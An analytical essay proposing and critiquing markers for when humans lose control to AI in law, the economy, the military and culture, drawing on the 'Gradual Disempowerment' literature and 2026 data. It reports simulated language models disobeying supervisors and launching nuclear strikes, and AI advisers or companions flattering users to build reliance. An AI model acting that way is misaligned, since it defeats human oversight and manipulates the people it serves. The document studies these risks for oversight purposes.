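Kulveit and colleagues propose three political metrics: how complex legislation is, how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, and how large a role AI plays in making policy, running the legal system and providing security. They treat legislative complexity as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. They imagine politicians who formally make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

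Legal complexity is a poor marker by itself, although researchers can measure the length of old laws to get a baseline from before AI. Tax law was too complicated for most taxpayers long before AI, and they hired accountants to deal with it. AI might also make a long law easier to understand, or help to write a short one whose effects nobody foresees.

It would be better to test legislators' understanding directly, by asking them to say without AI help what a bill they had just voted on would do in ten ordinary cases, such as whether a widow who rents out a room would lose her housing benefit. Many would have done badly in 2020 too, so the change since then matters more than the score. If legislators could answer only by asking the system that had drafted the bill, they would have no independent way to find out when the system was wrong.

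The same difficulty could affect the rules agencies make under those laws. In the United States, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who can't explain a rule will struggle to defend it in court, which might at least expose the problem.

AI can also weaken public consultation even when it works as intended. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) argues that focusing on the properties of individual models overlooks failures in the institutions that come to depend on them. For example, an agency that invited comments on a new rule might receive a million written with AI, all polite, relevant and lawful. The agency would probably need AI to read them, and its officials would then see only a summary.

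### Whether courts and voters can still change outcomes

The political metric closest to effective control is whether courts and elections still change what happens. Suppose a court rules that a benefits agency has wrongly refused payments to people with irregular work. The agency pays the twelve people who sued, but its software keeps refusing thousands of others in the same position, and nobody there knows how to change it without breaking something else. The court has kept its formal control, so an observer who counted rulings against the agency would think oversight was working well and would miss the continued refusals that a count of payments would show.

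To use this marker fairly, researchers would have to choose which rulings and elections to track in advance, write down what each should change, and check a year or two later. They would also need a baseline, because governments ignored some rulings and broke many promises before they used AI. A new government might keep its predecessor's budget because it faces the same debts and treaties, even if no AI system prevents it from making changes.

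Stable policy can also be a sign that government is working well. If AI systems predicted what voters wanted and provided it, elections would change very little. Researchers would learn most from cases in which people clearly want something that the systems would not have done anyway. If those cases became rare, it would be hard to tell whether the public was contented or powerless.

People also need to know about a failure before they can challenge it. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* warns that citizens may become unable to hold power accountable if institutions rely uncritically on AI that is hard to trace. It calls for AI-assisted decisions to be transparent enough for people to contest, but says American political trends make such safeguards unlikely.

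Niu looked for signs of this problem in data from several countries between 2016 and 2024. After adjusting for the growth of their AI industries, Niu found that countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These governments may handle failures internally, where voters never see them, or they may have fewer failures. Niu accepts that the data don't measure how safe the systems are, and presents the analysis as a test of plausibility. A shortage of public scandals is therefore weak evidence that people are still in control.

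Tests of courts and voters would also give a fairly late and imprecise date. An agency's refusal to carry out a court ruling can become clear within months, but most countries hold national elections only every four or five years. Researchers would probably need to see at least two changes of government to be confident that voting no longer made a difference, so they might confirm the loss of control almost a decade after it happened.

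## Economic markers: who earns, spends and allocates

The economic criterion concerns how much people earn, spend and allocate. Governments already publish figures on earning and spending, some quarterly, so these markers look more exact than tests of courts or elections. Allocation, or deciding what gets built and who gets the money to build it, is much harder to measure. It also matters most, because people could earn very little and still decide what the economy was for.

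### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profits, rent and interest. Kulveit and colleagues give a US baseline of about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), which they describe as stable for over a century. If AI took over nearly all work, the share would fall towards zero, and workers' bargaining power would fall with it.

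The newest official figures put the labour share below 60%, but how far below varies by source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% baseline. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports Commerce Department data for the whole economy, which put employees' pay at 49.6% of income in the third quarter. If that holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half.

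The second figure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. The Bureau's measure includes an estimate of those earnings, assuming they make as much per hour as employees. So when a plumber leaves a firm to work for herself, the second figure falls and the Bureau's barely moves, even though she does the same work. In 2026, only one of these official measures would have triggered a warning set at 50%.

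Taxes can also move the labour share. Suppose businesses produce 100, of which 53 goes to workers, 40 to owners and 7 to the government in customs duties and similar taxes. The labour share is 53%. If the duties rise to 12 and businesses pass the increase on to customers, measured output rises to 105 and the labour share falls to about 50.5%, even though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. Haver Analytics, a data company, excludes these taxes from its version of the labour share. Using data to early 2026, it concluded that the dramatic AI-driven fall many people expect "hasn't happened yet".

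Wages can mislead in the other direction, by rising when workers' position is not secure. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise while AI automates more and more tasks, then collapse before it has automated all of them. They rise at first because the economy is growing quickly but still needs people for the remaining tasks, which makes those people more valuable.

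### Household consumption

Household consumption, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 70% of US GDP, could hold up long after wages had collapsed, because people can also spend dividends and state benefits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes two stages distinguished by the economists Korinek and Lockwood. In the first, labour's share of income drops sharply but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems consume resources as well as producing them. The share of output that people consume would therefore fall mainly in the second stage, after labour's share of income had already dropped.

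Consumption matters for control because it influences much of the other spending in an economy. A company builds a bakery because it expects people to buy bread, so the 70% that households spend also influences part of the remaining 30%. But a low household share doesn't prove that people have lost control. Chinese households have for years consumed only around 40% of their country's output, largely because Chinese companies and governments invest so much, and humans make those investment decisions.

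The following figures are invented, to illustrate the problem:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Household consumption | 70 | 200 |
| Everything else | 30 | 800 |
| Households' share | 70% | 20% |

If an economy's total income grows from 100 to 1,000 units while people's share falls from 70% to 20%, their income still nearly triples, from 70 to 200. Whether they have lost control depends on who directs the other 800.

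Perhaps they do. They already have most of what they want to buy, so through their votes and savings they put the 800 into sea walls, medical research and a base on the Moon. If they lose interest in the Moon base, work on it stops. Their low share of consumption is a choice, and they control more of their economy's direction than any population before them.

Or perhaps companies run by AI systems spend the 800 on chips, mines and power stations, mostly to supply one another. Any company's board could order it to stop, but its competitors would take its customers. A government that tried to divert a tenth of the money to housing would bankrupt the companies whose taxes fund it. In that case, people have lost control of four-fifths of the economy, even though every number in the table is the same as before.

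If a dozen human owners direct the 800, most people have lost control but humanity as a whole hasn't, so the two dates differ.

Real cases would be harder to sort, because some of the 800 would replace the machines that make the 200. An economist could ask whether an activity would shrink if people wanted less of what it eventually supplies. A power station that serves a bread factory passes this test, but one that serves a data centre designing power stations for other data centres may not.

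A family whose total consumption made it "nearly three times richer" on paper could also be unable to afford a second bedroom. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials while entertainment became very cheap. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that this competition might begin only after a long and comfortable period, once the machine economy had doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce. Tracking the share of an ordinary income spent on housing, food and heating would help to detect the change from relative to absolute disempowerment, but probably not the loss of control, which could come much earlier.

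### AI's share of output

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. AI models currently count as capital, even when they do work that people used to do, so a rise in income from AI is hard to distinguish from a rise in rents or oil profits.

It isn't clear whether the AI share should measure what people pay for AI or the value of the work it does. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that an AI system drafted and a lawyer spent ten minutes reading, and the firm paid the AI company $3. AI's share of that contract is $3 by the first measure. By the second, it is most of the $1,000, which is roughly what a lawyer's drafting used to be worth. The first measure could even shrink as competition lowered the price of AI, while the firm's lawyers forgot how to draft a contract without it. A small share therefore wouldn't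 show that people could do without AI, just as tap water accounts for very little of most countries' GDP even though people depend on it.

Taxation may provide better data. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for. Cloud computing companies would count the tokens and report the tax due, which would give governments a record of how much AI people use. But different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language, so a count would measure activity much better than value.

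Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work would not show who decides what work gets done. For example, a farmer whose robots pick every apple can still decide to replace the apple trees with pear trees.

### Investment without human review

Kulveit and colleagues propose two metrics that come closer to measuring allocation: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. Together, these suggest tracking the share of investment that goes ahead without any person reviewing it, which no statistical office seems to publish yet. The share should be measured by money rather than by number of decisions, because small routine purchases would otherwise dominate the figure. It also needs a baseline, since companies had handed some trading and logistics decisions to software long before modern AI.

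Companies could keep the figure low by having someone approve every purchase without reading it, a weakness that override rates share. The marker can also overstate the loss of control. The trustees of a pension fund might tell an AI system to earn as much as it can within a set level of risk, without reviewing any of its investments. All of the fund's money would count as unreviewed, but the trustees would still be in control if they could tell the system to stop funding data centres and start funding housing, and could afford the difference in returns.

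An auditor could test this by changing the instructions for a small, randomly chosen part of the fund and recording whether the money moved and what the change cost. If the money moved at a modest cost, the trustees had only delegated. The test would work less well for a whole economy, because one fund can sell its data centres to another, but all the funds together have no other fund to sell to.

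### Whether owning capital is enough

Some people accept that wages may collapse but don't expect to lose control, because people would still own the machines. Wiblin puts the case to Duvenaud that if people own and operate all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them, making them richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. In the invented economy, they would own the 800 as well as consume the 200.

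Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, allows that humanity could end up living well as rentiers, people who live off what they own. But he doesn't think ownership is enough to keep power when technology is advancing quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud uses the same example, saying that the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on a giant new source of wealth.

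Ownership may not have saved the aristocracy, but it seems to have slowed the decline by several generations. Some landowners made fortunes from the coal under their estates or the towns that spread across them, and the House of Lords could block legislation until 1911. Shareholders in AI companies would also be in a different position from the aristocrats, because they would own part of the new source of wealth, whereas the aristocrats owned land while other people owned the factories.

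Duvenaud's other example, the monarchy, avoids that problem. Kings once had absolute power and, in principle, owned everything, but they became figureheads who kept the title and had very little room to act. Similarly, people might formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy without producing anything in it, understanding it or deciding its direction. Duvenaud doubts that their property rights would be secure in practice, but he admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever, given how cheap it would be to keep them alive.

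The economist Tyler Cowen is also unconvinced. He sees no good argument that enough AI systems would collude against people, and thinks "checks and balances forever" much more likely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these objections and replies that the scenario doesn't need collusion. He argues that owners would let their AI systems act alone because a system that waits for permission loses to one that doesn't, and that some people would set up their systems to have no owner at all.

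Much of this disagreement depends on how much a business loses by letting humans veto its decisions. Owners could review every decision and lose very little in a business that makes a few large ones a year, such as dam building, but they couldn't review any in a business that makes thousands a second. If most of the economy came to resemble the second kind, Mowshowitz would probably be right about it, but nobody has measured how much of it does.

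Even without AI, people can own part of a company and have little influence over it. Tax Research UK (2026) makes this point about employee share schemes, in which workers usually hold a small minority stake that may pay dividends but almost never gives them much say in what the company does. Anyone using ownership as a marker should therefore check whether owners acting together can still change a company's course, because dividends might keep arriving for years after the owners had lost that ability.

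### Who pays for the state

A government could tax AI companies and distribute the money, which might keep household consumption high for as long as the government chose. Kulveit and colleagues think this would mainly shift the problem, because people would depend on the state, while the state would depend on AI companies and no longer on its people.

The evidence for this worry comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly off revenue from a source such as oil. A government that relies on ordinary taxes has reasons to educate its citizens and listen to them, but one with oil wells can manage with a small skilled workforce and the paid loyalty of the army and a few powerful families. Its citizens also have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money, since the money didn't come from them. A state living off AI could grow stronger even as it lost its taxpayers, unlike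 the western Roman emperors, who grew weaker when they lost Africa's taxes.

The matching marker is the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work. Taxes on labour are currently the largest source of government revenue, according to Irwin and colleagues. They also give a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise this way:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

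Here *α* is capital's share of income, so 1 − *α* is labour's share, and *ε* reflects how much people's taxable earnings shrink as the tax on them rises. If *ε* is 1, for example, a government can raise up to 37.5% of GDP by taxing work when labour's share is 60%, but only about 9% when it is 10%. So a government that wanted to keep relying on its workers for revenue might not be able to.

Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to give their citizens jobs, subsidies and public services. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. The Gulf monarchies are a better warning about relative disempowerment, since their citizens are often comfortable but have little say in who governs them.

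Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that taxes matter this much. He points to the politician Mitt Romney's much-criticised remarks about the 47% of Americans who supposedly paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. He thinks any influence ordinary people have comes from what they could do if pushed too far, such as strike, rebel or stop turning up to work.

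Norway also complicates the argument, because it found large amounts of oil and stayed a democracy. But it had strong institutions before the oil came, and it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work. It suggests that countries may respond differently to the same AI revenue, depending on their earlier institutions. The tax marker is therefore best read as a measure of how much reason a government has to listen to its citizens, since a government might keep listening for years after it lost that reason.

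### What the labour market shows in 2026

Journalists have given conflicting accounts of how the record-low labour share relates to AI. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) places the fall "amid the AI boom", while the headline on Roytburg (2026), *'I don't think there's a floor'*, places it before the boom.

The timing suggests that AI did not start the fall in labour's share of US national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, so it has since dropped by about eleven percentage points. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

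The fall has sped up lately. The yearly changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) imply a drop of about one and a half points over the two years to the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the average pace since 2000. But two years is a short period, and the figures can be revised. The Bureau's first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1%, as reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, and it later cut this to 53.7%.

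If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, people would probably be working less and output per hour would be growing unusually fast. Neither had happened by mid-2026. Hours worked in nonfarm businesses were 0.2% higher than a year earlier, and output per hour had grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. Labor's share of output fell over the latest year because output per hour rose by 2.2% while hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1%. In early December, International Business Times reported that new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest for decades.

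Other explanations for the productivity gains have little to do with AI. The Indeed Hiring Lab attributes them to a recovery from the slump that followed the 2022 hiring surge. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, gives a similar explanation in Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), and also cites a decade of earlier automation.

Some evidence does point to AI. Employers blamed AI for about 16% of the roughly 300,000 job cuts they announced in the first four months of 2026, according to AllMind's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar*. They may prefer that explanation to admitting that they hired too many people. Irwin and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worse while experienced workers were largely unaffected. That could be an early sign of a larger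 effect, since an economy that stops training junior workers will eventually have no experienced workers left.

Barr takes both possibilities seriously. In his February 2026 speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, he described the job market as stabilising after a slow summer. HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech of rapid growth that would leave many people "essentially unemployable".

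Better data on jobs might settle how much of the fall is due to AI, but they couldn't show whether people were losing control. Automation has pushed down workers' share of income before. Between about 1790 and 1830, a period economists call Engels' pause, British wages stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. Someone who took a falling labour share as a sign that people were losing control to machines could have been misled for forty years. Many workers had no vote and little power over their employers, but human owners still decided what the looms wove, and wages later recovered.

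A company that replaces 500 clerks with AI looks the same in these statistics whether its directors still choose its strategy or only sign what the system proposes. To tell the difference, statisticians would need to ask companies who decides. The US Census Bureau, which already surveys businesses on whether they use AI, could also ask for the largest sum an AI system had committed in the past year without anyone's approval, and repeat the question every year while the sums are still small.

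## Military markers: who can use force and who can refuse

The military criterion concerns who can direct armed force and who can stop it by refusing. Force needs its own criterion because it can override other forms of control. A government with enough armed support can ignore parliamentary votes and shareholders' rights, but so far that support has always had to come from people.

### Why rulers have needed soldiers who could refuse

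Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which soldiers and police tie a government to the people it rules. First, the government can't treat soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Second, they can refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation. As a last resort, the rest of the population can revolt, and a revolt is much more likely to succeed when the army won't shoot.

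The need for soldiers has mattered in peacetime too. Drawing on Charles Tilly's work, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that wanted a motivated army had a reason to educate its citizens and give them political rights.

Refusing orders works mainly when many soldiers do it. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated three days later. In May 1989, a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced and imprisoned him, and his army went in without him.

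Soldiers have fired on crowds often enough that refusal is not a dependable safeguard. But a ruler has to guess beforehand whether soldiers will obey, and may decide not to risk the order. Because much of the effect of possible refusal is to deter orders from being given, counting refusals would be a poor marker. A year without any could mean that soldiers would obey every order, or that the government never gave one they might refuse.

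AI could replace the people who might refuse orders to use force. It could also make revolt less effective while every soldier is still human. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance more accurate and pervasive, perhaps enough for a state to predict unrest and break it up before it puts any pressure on the government. Observers who track only autonomous weapons would miss this change.

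### How many people must agree

The most direct marker is whether a state could use large-scale force without any person's cooperation. Probably none could in 2026, since people still build, arm and repair the weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not widely.

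A yes-or-no marker like this would change very late. Counting the people who must agree before a government can use force (the decisive coalition) is more useful.

Suppose a government needs 6,000 of its 10,000 soldiers to clear protesters from the capital. If half the soldiers refuse, the government fails. Now suppose it buys armed drones that 20 operators can run. Even if 99% of the soldiers refuse, the remaining 100 are more than enough, so the government no longer needs the support of most of the army. A count of soldiers would not show this change, because the army still has 10,000.

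The 20 operators depend on mechanics, armourers and power-station staff, who could stop work. A strike would matter more in a long occupation than in a one-day crackdown. An analyst should therefore estimate both how many people are needed to use force for a day and how many are needed to keep it up for a year. The figure for a year might stay in the thousands until machines also did most of the repairs and manufacturing.

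At 20, some people would still control force, but most would not. This marker is more useful for dating when the majority loses control than when the last few humans do.

Developers could also train AI systems to reject unlawful orders, and a weapon that reliably wouldn't fire on a peaceful crowd would be a better safeguard than many armies have been. But the government buying the weapon could ask for a version without that training or have someone remove it later, and it can't remove a conscript's conscience in the same way.

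AI systems might also use force when people had told them not to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played military or political leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 experiment tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about real weapons. But they suggest that a government that replaced people who might disobey with AI systems would not necessarily get obedience.

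### How long a person has to judge

A government can keep people in the chain of command and still leave them very little time to think. The US military's Maven system, built by Palantir, uses AI to help staff sort intelligence and find targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

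The average time available to review each target is easy to work out:

time per target = (reviewers on duty × 24 hours) ÷ number of targets

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86.4 seconds for each. Twenty people splitting the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes per target, or about 14 if two of them had to check each one.

This arithmetic limits the average time a given number of reviewers could spend on each target, but it does not show what review took place. Staff may have examined some of the targets before the war, when they had much more time. An average can also hide large differences, since a careful team might spend an hour on a city building and a few seconds on a radar station in the desert.

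#### The school in Minab

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The cause is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

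Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Amodei may well be right that a human decided, but that would establish only formal control. Whether anyone had effective control depends on which of the reported causes is true. If the intelligence was out of date, giving a reviewer half an hour instead of a minute might not have helped unless they used the time to get a newer picture. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, that person noticed the problem but couldn't stop the strike. If staff trusted the AI too much, the failure was automation bias, which more reviewers might not have prevented.

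People have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed faulty maps. So even if old data led to the Minab strike, that would not show that people had lost control of force. Maven's records would be better evidence if they show how long each reviewer had a file open, what else they looked at, and how often they rejected a target.

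#### When seconds are enough

Short decision times don't always mean that people have lost control. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time. The captain decides whether to switch the gun on, and can consider whether any civilian aircraft are nearby. A captain who turns it on for an hour over an empty sea probably has more control than an officer who personally approves 1,000 targets in a day. Decision time should therefore be measured as how long someone has to make the decision that fixes what the weapon can hit.

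### Whether forces could fight with their AI switched off

An off switch for military AI is only useful if a commander's forces can still fight well enough without the AI. An army could test this by having a brigade fight a week-long exercise without AI against an opponent that still has it.

Suppose the brigade can find and strike 200 targets a day with AI and 20 without it. Twenty might be plenty against an enemy that had also switched off its AI, but the brigade would probably lose to one that hadn't. So a country could become unable to do without AI because of what its rival bought, even if its own forces hadn't changed. The brigade's result without AI would also get worse over time if new officers never learned to plan an attack unaided.

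A military can depend on AI, as it depends on electricity, without losing control to it. A bad result in the exercise is a sign of how hard it would be to take decisions back from AI. It becomes evidence of lost control when the AI also chooses the targets and the timing, and commanders can't change how it chooses.

Rivals could reduce that disadvantage by agreeing to switch off their AI systems together, but each would want proof that the other had done so. Nuclear arms control could provide such proof. Fujimoto and Benz cite a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Two drones could be physically identical while one waits for a person's approval and the other doesn't, and an owner could change that setting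 after the inspectors left.

### What "meaningful human control" requires

Any such agreement would also need to define human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments have not agreed on that phrase, and United Nations drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch says the substance matters more than the term, and objects that the draft doesn't clearly ban weapons without such control.

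The fullest description of what control involves is in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under the December 2025 version, states should make sure that:

- a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses whether its use is legal
- the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
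- the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention
- someone can deactivate it in time, or it can disable itself.

None of this requires a person to approve each shot. Turkey's delegate said in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. That is sensible for a ship's gun, but it leaves a great deal to the commanders who set the limits, because a limit on "the number of attacks" could be three or 3,000.

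The experts agreed on a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari, analyses the report's definition, which covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. On a plain reading, a system that only recommends targets falls outside the definition if a person approves each one, however quickly. But Sari notes that the word "capable" could bring in sensors and analysis software only because they might feed information to an autonomous weapon. Lawyers could probably argue either way about whether the definition covers a system like Maven.

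An earlier draft extended the definition to weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", a passage quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). Article 36, which campaigns on weapons, supported the passage as a way to close loopholes, but the December 2025 draft no longer contained it. Without it, a government has a reason to keep someone clicking "approve", even if that person has no time to read what they are approving.

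The rules also leave a gap in policing, where refusal matters most. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objects that the July 2026 draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It warns that if anyone developed such weapons, police and other security forces might use them too. The draft rests on the laws of war, which apply only in armed conflict, and most crackdowns on protesters don't count as armed conflict. The ICRC thinks using these weapons in policing would probably violate human rights law. That may restrain many governments, but those most willing to fire on their citizens are the least likely to be deterred by it.

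### What the UN decided in November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member countries. On 21 November 2026, a conference held under the treaty in Geneva gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

A large majority of states wanted more. JURIST reports that, by one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

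At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control of weapons important but wanted each state to choose the form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If that view prevailed, almost every government could truthfully report that its weapons were under human control, and the reports would be useless as a marker. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes to the experts' text, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

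The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided in Geneva, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Both the praise and the concern are reasonable. After more than ten years of talks, governments at least have a shared text to work from, but even if the experts finish on time, armed forces will have had two more years to buy weapons and build their training around them.

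### How much weight force deserves

A loss of control over force may be the hardest kind to reverse. People who have lost their economic influence might still vote for higher taxes on AI companies, or revolt if the vote made no difference. If the state could put down a revolt without many people's agreement, people would keep these remedies only as long as whoever directed the force allowed it.

It may also be the last kind that anyone notices. A government that could rule without its soldiers' consent might have no reason to try, especially if most people were comfortable, as they could be under relative disempowerment. The first clear evidence might be a crackdown that succeeded when everyone expected the troops to refuse. Military secrecy makes earlier evidence hard to get, although purchasing records and exercises could provide some.

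Even if people notice military automation last, it could happen while most office work still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push them towards military AI early.

The criterion is much less useful for showing that humans are still in control. A state could keep a fully human army and lose control almost everywhere else. Its soldiers could still refuse orders to shoot, but no one would be giving those orders. The important decisions would be about investment, benefits and legislation, and soldiers can't refuse orders that pass from one computer to another. If the army took those decisions back, that would be a coup, and the generals might depend on the same AI systems as the ministers they had removed.

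Soldiers who can refuse orders don't always serve the public, as the western Roman emperors found when they came to rely on allied barbarian forces. An army's ability to refuse orders limits what a government can do to people, but it doesn't give those people a say in anything else.

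## Cultural markers: who shapes what people believe and want

The cultural criterion concerns who shapes what people believe and want. A loss of control here is harder to detect than under the other criteria. Workers know when they lose a job to AI, but people whose wishes have changed may not notice, because they judge the change by their new wishes.

Suppose a man sings in a choir every Thursday. He starts spending his evenings talking to an AI companion that is always available and always seems interested. Two years later he has left the choir and says he never much enjoyed it. He might have lost interest in singing anyway, or the companion may have put him off by agreeing every time he complained about the other singers. In either case, he would say he was satisfied if surveyed.

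Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture is harder to judge than the economy because it shapes the preferences people judge it by. They are right that researchers can still study how a culture affects people's welfare, but people can fare well in a culture they have no part in steering. In 1974, the social theorist Steven Lukes described the shaping of wants as a form of power. According to Oberman's (2026) summary of the idea in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the typical sign of this power is that the people subject to it report no grievance. An observer would therefore expect high satisfaction whether people were fully in control or had lost control completely.

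### What to use instead of approval

One alternative is to judge a change by the values people held before it. If the man's old diary shows that he loved the choir, leaving it counts as a loss. This test has the advantage that the companion can't rewrite the diary. But it counts every change of mind as damage. For example, many people who thought in 1950 that married women should stay at home later changed their minds and were glad they had.

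Another is to ask what people would endorse if they knew how they had come to their view and had time to reflect on it. The man might reread his conversations with the companion and decide that it had used flattery to draw him away from several friends, or that the choir really had been dull. This test comes closest to what most people mean when they call a view their own, and it allows for people changing their views as they learn. But nobody can observe what a person would think after ideal reflection, and if the man asks the companion to help him reflect, his answer may be unreliable.

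Researchers could also test whether people can still form views without AI. A city might pay 500 randomly chosen residents to do without AI for a month, then ask them whether to close a shopping street to cars and what the best argument against their view is. If their reasons got steadily worse each time the city repeated the test, residents would be losing the ability to make up their own minds.

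*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. The paper gives the example of navigating by the stars, a skill people can lose without being disempowered because they have GPS.

The month without AI is probably the most useful of these tests for dating a loss of control, because people who can't form a view unaided can't revise their goals either. It would miss people who can think for themselves but never do. For them, researchers would have to rely on the tests based on earlier values or reflection.

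### An index of what an adviser costs

Oberman gives a mathematical version of the earlier-values test for an AI system that can only give advice. Such a system seems safe, because people are free to ignore it. Oberman's objection is that they may ignore it less and less. The index of how much someone has lost is:

disempowerment = what the person could have attained alone at the start − what they can expect to attain now

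Both amounts use the person's initial values. Suppose a woman wants to learn Welsh. Each evening she can study, which is worth 1 to her, or watch videos, which is worth 0. Alone, she would study on all ten of the next ten evenings and score 10. She now has an adviser that always suggests videos, and she follows it 30% of the time. She can expect to study on seven evenings, so her index is 10 − 7 = 3. (Oberman also gives later evenings less weight, which this example leaves out.)

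The 30% is unlikely to stay fixed. In Oberman's model, some messages build reliance, for example by flattering the user:

new reliance = (1 − *δ*) × old reliance + *η* × (1 − old reliance)

Here *η* is how strongly a message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, it goes from zero to 10% after one such message and 19% after two.

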